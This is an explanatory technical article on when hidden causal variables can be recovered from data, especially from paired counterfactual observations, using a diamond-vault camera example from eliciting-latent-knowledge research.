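# Recovering hidden causal variables from paired observations, and whether this could separate the state of the world from an observer's evidence

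## What does it mean to recover a hidden variable, and why is ordinary data not enough?

Researchers in causal representation learning, a field between statistics and machine learning, try to recover the few hidden quantities that produced complex data, such as images or gene measurements, and the causal relations among those quantities. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, trace the field back to factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements by a few unseen factors. In one of their examples, a drug changes the microscope image of a cell. No single pixel captures the effect, and a biologist would rather describe it as a shift in some underlying feature of the cell.

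The main obstacle is that many different sets of hidden quantities can explain the same data equally well. Much of the theory therefore concerns the conditions under which every model that fits the data recovers the same hidden quantities. One family of theorems gives such conditions for pairs of observations that show the same situation before and after something in it changed. If those theorems apply to trained AI systems, they might help separate the actual state of the world from what a human would conclude from the available evidence, two quantities that usually match in those systems.

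### A vault, a diamond and a camera

The running example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which is about how to make a trained model report what it has inferred about events off camera. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a human watches through a camera. The world state $W$ is the diamond's position, and the evidence $E$ is its position in the camera picture. $W$ causes $E$, because a working camera films what is there. Someone can also alter $E$ without touching the diamond, for instance by feeding old footage into the cable. To keep the arithmetic simple, both variables are single numbers. $W$ is the diamond's distance in centimetres from the middle of its pedestal, negative to the left and positive to the right, and $E$ is the same distance as it appears in the picture.

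Suppose the vault's computer stores one long list of numbers, $x$, for each night. The list depends on both $W$ and $E$, but they are scrambled together, and no entry is labeled "position of the diamond" or "what the picture shows". $W$ and $E$ are then *latent variables*, quantities that help generate the data but do not appear in the record. The rule $g$ that turns them into the record, $x = g(W, E)$, is the *mixing function* (some papers call it the decoder).

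The results below assume that $g$ is invertible, so no two combinations of $W$ and $E$ produce the same record. This assumption would fail if $x$ were the camera picture alone, because a perfect forgery would look the same whether the diamond was present or gone, and no analysis of pictures could recover $W$. The theft has to leave a trace somewhere in $x$, such as in the reading of a weight sensor. The internal state of an AI model could also serve as $x$. Christiano and colleagues argue that a model must somehow represent the tampering in order to correctly predict the output of a tampered camera.

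A *structural causal model* states how $W$ and $E$ come about. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give, each variable inside the model gets its value from a function of its direct causes and of background variables, and the background variables follow some probability distribution. For the vault, two equations are enough:

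$$W := N_W, \qquad E := W + N_E .$$

The background variables $N_W$ and $N_E$ are called *noise terms*. The name is slightly misleading, because $N_W$ stands for everything that determines where the diamond is, and $N_E$ for everything other than the diamond that affects the picture, such as a vibrating camera mount. The sign $:=$ is directional, so changing $W$ affects $E$, but changing $E$ does not affect $W$.

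An *intervention* replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the others unchanged. Looping old footage into the cable replaces the second equation with $E := \tilde N_E$, where $\tilde N_E$ is the position shown in the old footage. The picture no longer depends on the diamond's position, so the intervention is *perfect*. Tilting the camera gives $E := W + 3 + N_E$. The picture is off by three centimetres but still depends on the diamond's position, so this intervention is *imperfect*, or soft. Both are *atomic*, because each replaces at most one equation. A thief who takes the diamond and also loops the footage replaces two equations, so that intervention is not atomic.

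Moving the diamond, $W := 7$, is also atomic, although it changes both variables. It replaces only the equation for $W$. The equation for $E$ still holds, so the picture changes to show the new position. An intervention is atomic if it replaces one equation, however many variables change value as a result.

### What counts as recovery

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as *identifiable* if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. In the paper's example of a model that fails this test, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation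 of 2 gives the same chance as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, and no number of tosses can distinguish them. A better estimation method would not help either, because identifiability depends only on the model and the kind of data.

The strict definition is too strong for latent variables. If $W$ is given in inches instead of centimetres, and the mixing function first multiplies it by 2.54, every record stays the same. The order of the variables is also arbitrary, since a model that lists $E$ first and $W$ second fits equally well. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, shows that reordering, rescaling and shifting are always possible when the mixing is linear. When the mixing is nonlinear, even a nonlinear rescaling such as $W^3$ can replace $W$. None of these changes loses any information about the diamond, so nobody tries to rule them out.

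The working definition therefore names the ambiguity it tolerates. Let a model consist of a mixing function $g$ and a distribution $p$ for the latent variables. Fix a class of models and a set $\mathcal S$ of allowed transformations. The latent variables are identifiable up to $\mathcal S$ if, whenever two models $(g, p)$ and $(g', p')$ in the class give the same distribution of $x$, the map

$$g'^{-1} \circ g$$

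belongs to $\mathcal S$. This map takes the latent values that one model assigns to a record and returns the values that the other model assigns to the same record. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) uses a definition of this form. It makes every identifiability claim depend on two choices, and both are worth checking in any theorem: how wide the class of models is, and how much $\mathcal S$ lets through. A narrow class makes uniqueness easy to prove and of little use if the true process lies outside it.

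Two choices of $\mathcal S$ matter most. *Elementwise recovery* allows reordering and an invertible rescaling of each variable by itself. For true variables $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and recovered variables $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_n$ it means

$$\hat z_{\sigma(i)} = h_i(z_i)$$

for some reordering $\sigma$ and invertible functions $h_i$. *Block recovery* asks for less. As Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, define it, the variables fall into groups, and each recovered group is an invertible function of one true group, with no promise about the members inside.

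Block recovery can be enough if the blocks separate the variables we need to tell apart. Suppose a recovered block of three numbers mixes the height, width and depth coordinates of a real diamond but contains no information about the picture. The block would still determine where the diamond is. A block that contained both $W$ and $E$ would be useless here, because the aim is to distinguish them.

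Even elementwise recovery doesn't establish which recovered variable is which. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a row of dominoes. One model records whether the $i$-th stone from the front is standing, another records whether the $i$-th stone from the back has fallen, and the two count as equivalent. In the vault example, elementwise recovery would give a rescaled $W$ and a rescaled $E$ as two separate numbers, and someone would still have to find out which was which. Moran and Aragam treat this as a separate problem of interpretation, which researchers usually address with labels or other outside information.

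### Rotating two Gaussian variables

In a simple case, the footage always comes from another day, so $W$ and $E$ are independent. Each follows a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). A researcher has as many nightly records as she likes, all drawn independently from this process. She also knows that the latent variables are independent standard Gaussians. Can she recover $W$?

Pick an angle $\theta$ and define two new variables by a rotation:

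$$W' = W\cos\theta + E\sin\theta, \qquad E' = -W\sin\theta + E\cos\theta .$$

The joint density of $W$ and $E$ is

$$p(w, e) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{w^2 + e^2}{2}\right),$$

which depends on the point $(w, e)$ only through its squared distance from the origin. Squaring and adding the two new variables gives $W'^2 + E'^2 = W^2 + E^2$, because the cross terms $2WE\sin\theta\cos\theta$ cancel and $\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta = 1$. A rotation also leaves areas unchanged, so no correction factor enters the density. $W'$ and $E'$ thus have exactly the distribution that $W$ and $E$ had, and they too are independent standard Gaussians.

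The second model's mixing function, $g'$, rotates its inputs back and then applies $g$, so $g'(W', E') = g(W, E) = x$ every night. The two models therefore produce the same record each night and the same distribution of records, and both meet every condition the researcher knows to hold.

In the vault example, a 45-degree rotation gives $W' = (W + E)/\sqrt 2$. Suppose that on one night the diamond lies 2 centimetres off centre while the picture shows it in the middle, and on another the diamond is in the middle while the picture shows it 2 centimetres off. On both nights, $W' = \sqrt 2$. A researcher who uses $W'$ as her variable for the diamond cannot tell these nights apart from its value, and no amount of further data of the same kind would expose the mistake.

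Only the Gaussian has this symmetry. If $W$ and $E$ are instead independent and uniform between $-1$ and $1$, the nights fill a square when plotted. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes the new coordinates dependent, because when $W'$ is close to its maximum of $\sqrt 2$, $E'$ has to be close to 0. A researcher who requires independent latent variables can therefore reject the rotated model. *Independent component analysis*, the standard method for splitting mixed signals into independent sources, relies on this fact. If the mixing is linear and invertible and at most one source is Gaussian, the sources are identifiable up to order, scale and shift. Hyvärinen and colleagues offer the intuition that a sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than its parts, so the least Gaussian combinations of the measurements are the sources.

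### Nonlinear mixing

The pixels of a picture or the internal state of a neural network are probably not a linear function of anything interesting. When the mixing function can be nonlinear, knowing that the sources are non-Gaussian no longer helps to recover them. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions if the space of mixing functions is unrestricted, and they constructed families of these solutions.

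One of the constructions goes back to the mathematician Georges Darmois in the early 1950s, and it works for almost any data. Here is how it applies to the vault.

1. Choose any blend of the two variables as the first coordinate, for instance $B = W + E$.
2. Look at all nights that share the same value of $B$, and give each night its percentile rank $R$ among them according to $W$.
3. By the definition of a percentile, $R$ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of $B$. So $R$ and $B$ are independent.
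4. Rescale $B$ and $R$ separately until each has any distribution one likes, including the distributions that $W$ and $E$ had.

The pair $(B, R)$ loses no information, because it determines $W$ and $E$. If $W$ and $E$ are independent, $(B, R)$ passes every test of independence that $(W, E)$ passes, even though $B$ is a blend of $W$ and $E$. Because $B$ was chosen freely, there are infinitely many such pairs. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) states that with nonlinear mixing, finding independent components and finding the true sources are different problems. Researchers had long tried to find the sources by looking only for independent components. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) lists such attempts from 1995 onwards, many of which trained neural networks to make their outputs share as little information as possible.

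Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, brought the point to deep learning, where "disentangled" was the usual word for a representation with one coordinate per factor. Their theorem assumes at least two latent variables with a joint density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, which means that the variables are continuous and independent. There are then infinitely many invertible maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while

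$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j .$$

Every new coordinate depends on every old one. One such map converts each variable to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, applies the Gaussian rotation, and converts the results back. For uniform variables this map is nonlinear, and so is the mixing function needed to compensate for it. The linear method allows only linear mixing functions, so its success does not contradict the theorem.

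Suppose an algorithm has found a representation that matches $W$ and $E$ perfectly. By the theorem, a second generative process, with latent variables $f(W, E)$, produces the same distribution of records, and the algorithm's representation thoroughly mixes that process's variables. The algorithm's only input is the records, which cannot determine which of the two processes produced them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data would not change this.

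Both impossibility results assume that the latent variables are independent, but in a working vault $W$ causes $E$, so the two are dependent. Dropping the assumption makes the problem worse, because the wider class adds dependent models to all the independent ones, and the data provide no new way to distinguish between them.

Recovering the true factors is impossible for arbitrary data, but real images have structure, and a particular network might still happen to find them. Locatello and colleagues tested this possibility by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths of regularization for each, 50 random seeds and seven sets of simple images. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. The experiment covered only variational autoencoders,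 which compress an image to a few numbers and rebuild it, as they stood in 2018, so other networks might do better. Still, the results suggest that relying on a lucky training run is a poor plan, especially for someone who has no labels to check the result.

Researchers can avoid this problem in two ways. The first is to restrict the class of models. Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, his annotated list of papers, that the 1999 work itself proposed an identifiable version with a strongly restricted nonlinearity. The second is to use data that contain more than independent draws from one fixed process. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that Darmois's construction requires independent draws of this kind, and they review proofs that time series can identify nonlinear sources when each source has enough regularity over time. Interventions provide another kind of richer data.

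### Three kinds of data

*Passive samples* are what the researcher has had so far: one record per night from a vault that nobody disturbs.

For *unpaired interventional data*, she also collects records from nights when someone fed a loop of old footage into the cable. She can compare the statistics of the two sets of records, but she can't pair a record from one set with a record from the other, because each night had its own diamond position and vibrations.

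A *counterfactual pair* consists of two records of the same night, one without the intervention and one with it. Brehmer and colleagues spell out how to generate such a pair. Draw all the noise terms and compute $W$, $E$ and the record $x$. Choose an intervention at random. Draw a new noise term for the variable it targets, keep all the other noise terms, and compute the second record $\tilde x$. With invented numbers, one night and two possible partners for it look like this:

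| | $N_W$ | $N_E$ | $W$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The night as it was | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| The same night with old footage | 2 | new draw: 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The same night with the diamond moved | new draw: 7 | 0.1 | 7 | 7.1 |

In the last row, the vibration is still 0.1 centimetres. An unpaired record from another night with the diamond at 7 would have had its own vibration.

These kinds of data correspond to the rungs of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the ladder of causation. Passive samples belong to the rung of *association*, or seeing, which covers questions like "What can we infer about a disease from a symptom?" Unpaired interventional data belong to the rung of *intervention*, or doing, which covers questions like "If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?" Counterfactual pairs belong to the *counterfactual* rung, or imagining, which covers questions like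 "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Bareinboim and colleagues, who give these examples, proved that for almost all structural causal models, data from a lower rung leave some questions on a higher rung unanswered.

The vault shows both gaps, even if we suppose for the moment that $W$ and $E$ are known. Let $N_W$ and $N_E$ be independent standard Gaussians. Then $W$ has variance 1, $E$ has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. A backwards model, in which the picture moves the diamond, gives the same numbers:

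$$E := \sqrt 2\, M_1, \qquad W := \tfrac12 E + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2} M_2,$$

with $M_1$ and $M_2$ again independent standard Gaussians. No collection of undisturbed nights can refute it. One batch of nights with looped footage can, because the backwards model predicts that the diamond's position will follow the old footage.

We can see the gap between intervention and counterfactual by changing the original model so that the vibration acts with the opposite sign whenever the diamond is far to the right: $E := W + N_E$ if $W < 5$, and $E := W - N_E$ otherwise. A Gaussian with mean 0 is symmetric, so both models give the same statistics for undisturbed nights, nights with a moved diamond and nights with looped footage. They differ only in the pairs they produce. For the night in the table, moving the diamond to 7 changes the picture to 7.1 in the original model and to 6.9 in the altered one.

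Counterfactual pairs are harder to obtain. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, observes that randomized trials can estimate interventional quantities, while counterfactual quantities require knowledge of the structural equations. Nobody can live through the same night twice, but a simulator can replay it exactly. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that video of someone acting on a system may approximate such pairs, provided that little else changes between frames. According to *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022), counterfactual pairs contain much more information than interventional distributions alone.

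In the table, replacing the live picture with old footage changes only $E$, while $W$ stays at 2. In the coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, which passive samples could not rule out, the same replacement lowers both variables, $W'$ from 2.90 to 1.41 and $E'$ from 0.07 to $-1.41$.

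## What do matched pairs of observations add when the hidden variables are independent?

A counterfactual pair can rule out the rotated coordinates, because both of them change when old footage replaces only the picture. A researcher who knows that only one latent variable changed can require that exactly one variable in her model change too, and the rotated model doesn't meet that requirement.

The argument is simplest when the latent variables are independent, as they are when the vault's footage always comes from another day. Each variable is then just its own noise term, so drawing a new value for one doesn't change the others. If the variables cause one another, a single intervention can change several, and the theorems need a different proof.

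The literature calls the true latent variables *factors*, a term that distinguishes them from the *learned variables* in a researcher's model.

### Three kinds of partial knowledge

Computer drawings can vary in size, shape and colour. Labels for all three factors would solve the problem, but they take a lot of work to collect. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked what a researcher can guarantee with less information. In *restricted labelling*, she records only some factors of each drawing, such as size. In *match pairing*, she has pairs of drawings that agree on a known set of factors, while the other factors take new values. She need not know the shared values. Photographing different people in the same glasses, for example, is easier than defining labels for styles of glasses. In *rank pairing*, she has two unrelated drawings and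 knows which one has the higher value of a single factor, such as size.

The two extreme forms of match pairing are *share pairs*, whose observations have only one factor in common, and *change pairs*, whose observations differ in only one factor. When the factors are independent, a change pair is a counterfactual pair for a perfect atomic intervention.

The researcher then fits a model whose own pairs have the same distribution as the real ones. Let $g$ be the true mixing function and $\hat g$ the learned one, let $I$ be the set of shared factors and $\bar I$ the remaining ones, and let a prime mark a fresh draw. The requirement is

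$$\big(g(z_I, z_{\bar I}),\; g(z_I, z'_{\bar I})\big) \overset{d}{=} \big(\hat g(\hat z_I, \hat z_{\bar I}),\; \hat g(\hat z_I, \hat z'_{\bar I})\big),$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as".

### Consistency and restrictiveness

A learned variable for size should have two properties. The first, which Shu and colleagues call *consistency*, is that the size of the drawn object stays fixed as long as the variable does, whatever the other learned variables do. The second, *restrictiveness*, is that changing only this variable changes only the object's size.

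To write them down, let $h = g^{-1} \circ \hat g$. This map takes values of the learned variables, produces the drawing they stand for, and reads the true factors off it. The learned variables $\hat z_I$ are consistent with the factors $z_I$, written $C(I)$, if

$$\mathbb E\,\big\| h_I(\hat z_I, \hat z_{\bar I}) - h_I(\hat z_I, \hat z'_{\bar I}) \big\|^2 = 0,$$

with $\hat z_I$ drawn once and the rest drawn twice, independently, given $\hat z_I$. They are restricted to $z_I$, written $R(I)$, if

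$$\mathbb E\,\big\| h_{\bar I}(\hat z_I, \hat z_{\bar I}) - h_{\bar I}(\hat z'_I, \hat z_{\bar I}) \big\|^2 = 0,$$

with $\hat z_{\bar I}$ drawn once and $\hat z_I$ twice.

Neither property implies the other. Treat size and colour as numbers, and suppose a model has size $= \hat z_1$ and colour $= \hat z_3 + \hat z_1$. Fixing $\hat z_1$ fixes the size, so $\hat z_1$ is consistent with size, but it is not restricted to size because changing it alone also changes the colour. Now suppose a model has size $= \hat z_1 + \hat z_3$ and colour $= \hat z_3$. Changing $\hat z_1$ alone changes only the size, so $\hat z_1$ is restricted to size, but it is not consistent with size because the size can change while $\hat z_1$ stays fixed.

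When both properties hold for $I$ and the model matches the data, we have block recovery: $z_I$ is an invertible function of $\hat z_I$, and the other factors are an invertible function of the other learned variables. If this holds for each factor separately, it is elementwise recovery. Elementwise recovery usually leaves the order of the factors unknown, but here the researcher can match each learned variable to its factor because she knew which factors her pairs shared.

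Shu and colleagues proved that each of the three kinds of supervision on a set $I$ guarantees $C(I)$, provided the fitted model reproduces the data distribution exactly. The proof for match pairing is short. In every real pair, a perfect measurement of the shared factors gives the same reading for both drawings. The generated pairs have the same distribution, so their readings match too. Both drawings in a generated pair are made with the same $\hat z_I$, so holding $\hat z_I$ fixed also holds the true factors in $I$ fixed, which is $C(I)$.

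This argument doesn't establish $R(I)$, and a counterexample from the same paper proves that pairs matched on $I$ can't guarantee it. In the counterexample, the first factor is an angle, uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, and the other two are the coordinates of a point spread uniformly over a disc. The true mixing function outputs the three numbers unchanged. A rival model uses its first variable as the angle and also rotates the point by that angle. A uniform disc looks the same after any rotation, so the rival generates the right distribution, including the right pairs with a shared angle. Its first variable is consistent with the angle, but changing that variable alone also moves the point. Labels for the angle don't help, because the first variable equals the angle in both models. The example also works with three fully independent factors if the point's coordinates are standard Gaussians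 instead.

### Rules for combining guarantees

The way out is to combine several sets of pairs. Shu and colleagues supply the rules. By the *union rule*, if consistency holds for two sets $I$ and $J$, it also holds for $I \cup J$. By the *intersection rule*, it holds for $I \cap J$ too. Both rules apply to restrictiveness as well. The *complement rule* connects the two properties:

$$C(I) \Leftrightarrow R(\bar I).$$

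This follows from the definitions. If changing the other learned variables never changes the factors in $I$, those variables affect only the factors outside $I$.

In the drawings, factor 1 is size, factor 2 is shape and factor 3 is colour. The researcher first collects change pairs for size. The drawings in each pair share shape and colour, so the theorem gives $C(\{2,3\})$. By the complement rule, this is equivalent to $R(\{1\})$, which means that changing the size variable changes only the size. She then collects change pairs for colour, which give $C(\{1,2\})$ and $R(\{3\})$. The intersection of $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ is $\{2\}$, so she also gets $C(\{2\})$, which means that holding the shape variable fixed keeps the shape fixed, even though the shape never changed within any of her pairs.

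She still lacks $R(\{2\})$, so changing the shape variable could also alter the size or the colour, much as the angle rotated the point. Change pairs for shape supply $R(\{2\})$. The union rule then combines $R(\{1\})$ and $R(\{2\})$ into $R(\{1,2\})$, which is the same as $C(\{3\})$, and the same step works for the other two factors. All three learned variables are now consistent and restricted.

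Two of the rules, the union of restrictiveness and the intersection of consistency, depend on which combinations of factors occur. Suppose small drawings are always bluish and large ones always reddish, with nothing in between. Changing only the size or only the colour may leave the shape unchanged within each group, but the shape could still differ between the groups, because changing one factor at a time never leads from one group to the other. Shu and colleagues therefore require *zig-zag connectedness*, which means that the combinations in question must be linked by steps that each change only factors in $I$ or only factors in $J$ and pass only through combinations that occur. Independent factors always meet this condition, since one can change the size first and then the colour. Dependent factors are also allowed if they meet the condition and the unshared factors are drawn from their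 distribution given the shared ones.

Independence plays a larger role in later versions of the calculus. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) calls its rules for recovered blocks *identifiability algebra*. The overlap of two recovered blocks is always recoverable, but the part of one block outside the other is recoverable only if it is independent of the overlap. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about variables that no known invariance covers. The data do not identify these variables in general, but can do so under independence.

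### Testing the guarantees

Shu and colleagues tested these predictions on five collections of simple images. They used generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. On Shapes3D, a set of pictures of one object in a room with six factors such as wall colour and object size, they trained 864 models, each with supervision aimed at a single guarantee. They then trained an encoder to invert each generator and scored its consistency as

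$$1 - \frac{\text{mean squared change in } \hat z_I \text{ between images that share } z_I}{\text{mean squared change in } \hat z_I \text{ between unrelated images}} .$$

A perfect encoder scores 1. Computing the score requires only images and pairs, so researchers can use it to choose among trained models without knowing any of the true values.

The scores largely followed the theory. The team also tested the intersection rule in six settings, each with two kinds of pairs that changed different but overlapping sets of factors. In five of the settings, the learned variables for the overlap were restricted, as predicted. The team traced the exception to a training setting that kept the network from matching the data. With pairs for every factor, the models scored high on all five collections, and on some measures they beat models trained on full labels.

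Consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across the 864 models, a result the theory did not predict, although the supervision for each model guaranteed only one of them. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the networks' inductive bias, meaning their tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others. They suspect that it led earlier researchers to believe that labels or share pairs for one factor were enough to disentangle it. However, a model can have one property without the other. Among more than 10,000 models from an earlier study without supervision, they found one whose colour variable also changed the type of object. In another, a variable changed only the colour, but the colour it produced depended on the other variables. Checking one property is therefore often enough to judge both correctly, but it cannot reveal the cases where the other property fails.

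### When nobody knows which factors changed

All of this requires knowing which factors a pair shares. Between two video frames of a robot arm, the arm, the object or the lighting may have changed, and usually nobody records which. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that researchers don't need this information if they know how many factors changed.

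In their setup, nature draws $d$ factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ and produces the first image. It then picks a random set $S$ of $d-k$ factors to keep, draws new values for the other $k$, and produces the second image with the same mixing function. The theorem assumes that:

1. the factors are independent and continuous, and all of them, including the new values, follow the same distribution;
2. the mixing function is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse;
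3. $k$ is the same for every pair, and the researcher knows it;
4. two independently drawn sets of shared factors, $S$ and $S'$, can overlap in exactly one factor, whichever factor that is: $P(S \cap S' = \{i\}) > 0$ for every $i$;
5. the researcher has unlimited pairs.

Every model of this form that reproduces the distribution of the pairs then recovers the factors elementwise. The requirement of a common distribution is less restrictive than it looks, because rescaling can turn any continuous variable into a uniform one. The fourth assumption, the *overlap condition*, isolates single factors.

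With three factors, one of which changes in each pair, the possible shared sets are $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. In pairs that share factors 1 and 2, two learned variables must stay fixed. Neither can depend on factor 3, which has almost certainly changed, so both are functions of factors 1 and 2. Likewise, the two learned variables that stay fixed when factors 1 and 3 do are functions of factors 1 and 3. There are only three learned variables, so the two groups have at least one in common. They can't have two in common, because both would then depend only on factor 1, and a single factor cannot determine two independent variables. The one common variable therefore depends only on factor 1. Repeating this argument for the other factors completes the recovery. The argument uses the intersection rule for consistency, but the researcher doesn't know which factors each pair shares, so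 the order of the learned variables stays unknown.

The published proof makes the stronger claim that, even when $S$ never varies, the learned variables that change must depend only on the changed factors. The Gaussian version of Shu and colleagues' rotation example contradicts this. The point's coordinates change in every pair, but the rival's versions of them still depend on the shared angle. The theorem still holds, because the overlap argument uses only the learned variables that stay fixed.

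The overlap condition is also stricter than necessary. Two sets of $d-k$ factors have at least $d-2k$ factors in common, so an overlap of exactly one is possible only if $d \le 2k+1$. The condition therefore fails with four factors and one change per pair. The argument still works in this case, because it can use three sets instead of two. For example, the shared sets $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{1,2,4\}$ and $\{1,3,4\}$ have only factor 1 in common. It is enough that, for each factor, the shared sets containing it have no other factor in common.

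### Factors that only change together

Sometimes no combination of pairs isolates a factor. Suppose two balls lie on a table, where factors 1 and 2 are the horizontal and vertical position of the first ball, and factors 3 and 4 are those of the second. If exactly one ball moves between the two observations in each pair, and both its coordinates change, the changed factors are always $\{1,2\}$ or $\{3,4\}$. Any two shared sets are then either identical or disjoint, so they never overlap in exactly one factor.

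Let the four factors be independent standard Gaussians, and rotate the first ball's coordinates by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

If the first ball moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, both $u_1$ and $u_2$ change, $u_1$ from 0.71 to 1.41 and $u_2$ from $-0.71$ to 1.41. If the second ball moves instead, neither changes. The model with $u_1, u_2, z_3, z_4$ therefore has exactly two changes per pair, like the true one, and its variables are also independent standard Gaussians. The researcher cannot tell the models apart, however many more pairs of this kind she collects. She can separate the variables into the blocks $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, one for each ball, but she cannot learn which direction is horizontal.

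The researcher can reject the rotated model if someone sometimes shifts both balls horizontally. This move changes two factors in the true model, 1 and 3, but three in the rotated model, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $z_3$. If someone also sometimes shifts both balls vertically, the overlap condition holds for all four factors.

### An algorithm for unlabelled pairs

The theorem does not provide a training method, and in practice $k$ is often unknown. Locatello and colleagues adapted the variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives a mean and a variance for each learned variable. Their algorithm processes a pair as follows:

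1. Encode both images.
2. For each learned variable $i$, compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\delta_i$, a measure of how far apart the two encodings are.
3. Set the threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, $\tau = \tfrac12(\max_i \delta_i + \min_i \delta_i)$.
4. Where $\delta_i < \tau$, treat the variable as shared and replace both encodings with an average.
5. Rebuild both images from the resulting codes, and train the network to reduce the error.

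For example, if the divergences are 0.02, 0.05, 3.1 and 0.04, the threshold is 1.56, and only the third variable keeps separate values for the two images. An averaged variable has the same value for both images, so the network must encode any difference between them in the variables it doesn't average.

The threshold is a heuristic. If the divergences are 0, 1 and 10, the threshold is 5, and the algorithm averages away the second factor even though it changed. So Locatello and colleagues seem to go too far when they remark that the threshold always finds the right $k$ once the encoder has separated the factors. The method also assumes that at least one factor stayed the same.

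To test it, the team trained more than 15,000 models on five image collections, about 9,000 without supervision and 6,000 on pairs. The table gives median scores on the DCI disentanglement measure for pairs with a random number of changed factors. A score of 100 means that each learned variable helps to predict only one factor. Of the two paired methods, one averages by taking the arithmetic mean of the encodings and the other by multiplying the two distributions.

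| Images | Best of six unsupervised methods | Pairs, arithmetic mean | Pairs, product |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 30.4 | 47.9 | 29.4 |
| SmallNORB (toys) | 32.7 | 33.8 | 34.1 |
| Cars3D | 27.8 | 54.0 | 45.6 |
| Shapes3D | 70.9 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm) | 28.7 | 40.1 | 28.5 |

Pairs clearly help with the arithmetic mean, except on SmallNORB, where the gain is about a point. With the product, they make no real difference on three of the five datasets. Only Shapes3D comes close to the full recovery that the theorem guarantees. But the experiments don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because the datasets' factors take discrete values and the training data are finite.

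Pairs also made it easier to choose a model, because the error in reconstructing the images was a usable guide to which models were good. The 2018 study of unsupervised methods had found no way to identify the good models without labels.

The scores were best when only one factor changed per pair, and fell towards those of an ordinary autoencoder as more factors changed. Correct information about which factor had changed generally improved the scores further. But when the team identified only one of several changed factors, methods that relied on this information did markedly worse, especially on datasets with many factors. In such cases, letting the algorithm estimate which factors changed works better.

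### Replacing independence with regular changes

The adaptive algorithm may work even when the hidden variables are not fully independent, although its theorem assumes that they are. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports tests in which pairs of factors were correlated in the training images. When the two images in each observation pair differed in only one factor, the algorithm still separated the correlated factors, often with a perfect score.

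Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, removed the assumption from the theory. Their factors can follow any continuous distribution over the whole space, with any dependence among them. In exchange, the changes have to be very regular. The $k$-th change adds a fixed vector $\delta_k$ to the factors, the same one for every image, and each starting image comes with the results of all the changes. (If the changes are diverse enough, one per image can do, as long as similar images receive different changes.) The researcher doesn't know the vectors. She guesses a $\delta'_k$ for each and looks for an encoder $f$ with

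$$f(\tilde x_k) = f(x) + \delta'_k .$$

Let $a = f \circ g$ be the map from the factors to the learned variables. The equation becomes $a(z + \delta_k) = a(z) + \delta'_k$, so $a$ has the same slope before and after each shift. If the shifts span all directions and $a$ meets a regularity condition, $a$ must be linear apart from a constant, $\hat z = Az + c$. If every true shift and every guess changes only one variable, each column of $A$ has only one non-zero entry, so the factors are recovered elementwise.

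The regularity condition excludes, by assumption, maps that satisfy the equation but still mix the factors. Suppose there are two factors and each shift adds 1 to one of them. The map $a(z) = (z_1 + 0.1\sin 2\pi z_2,\; z_2)$ satisfies the equation exactly, because the sine repeats after every whole step, yet its first output depends on both factors. If the data also included a shift of $z_2$ by $\sqrt 2$, they would rule out this map without the condition.

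When changes affect whole blocks, Ahuja and colleagues get the same answer as in the example of the balls. A researcher who knows which changes affect the same block recovers each non-overlapping block up to a linear mixture of its members. If blocks overlap, she recovers the overlaps. With the blocks $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$, $\{3,4\}$ and $\{4,1\}$, one learned variable must be a linear combination of factors 1 and 2 and also of factors 4 and 1. The two combinations are equal for all values only if the weights on factors 2 and 4 are zero, so the variable is a multiple of factor 1. Each of the four factors lies in two blocks that share nothing else, so each is recovered up to scale.

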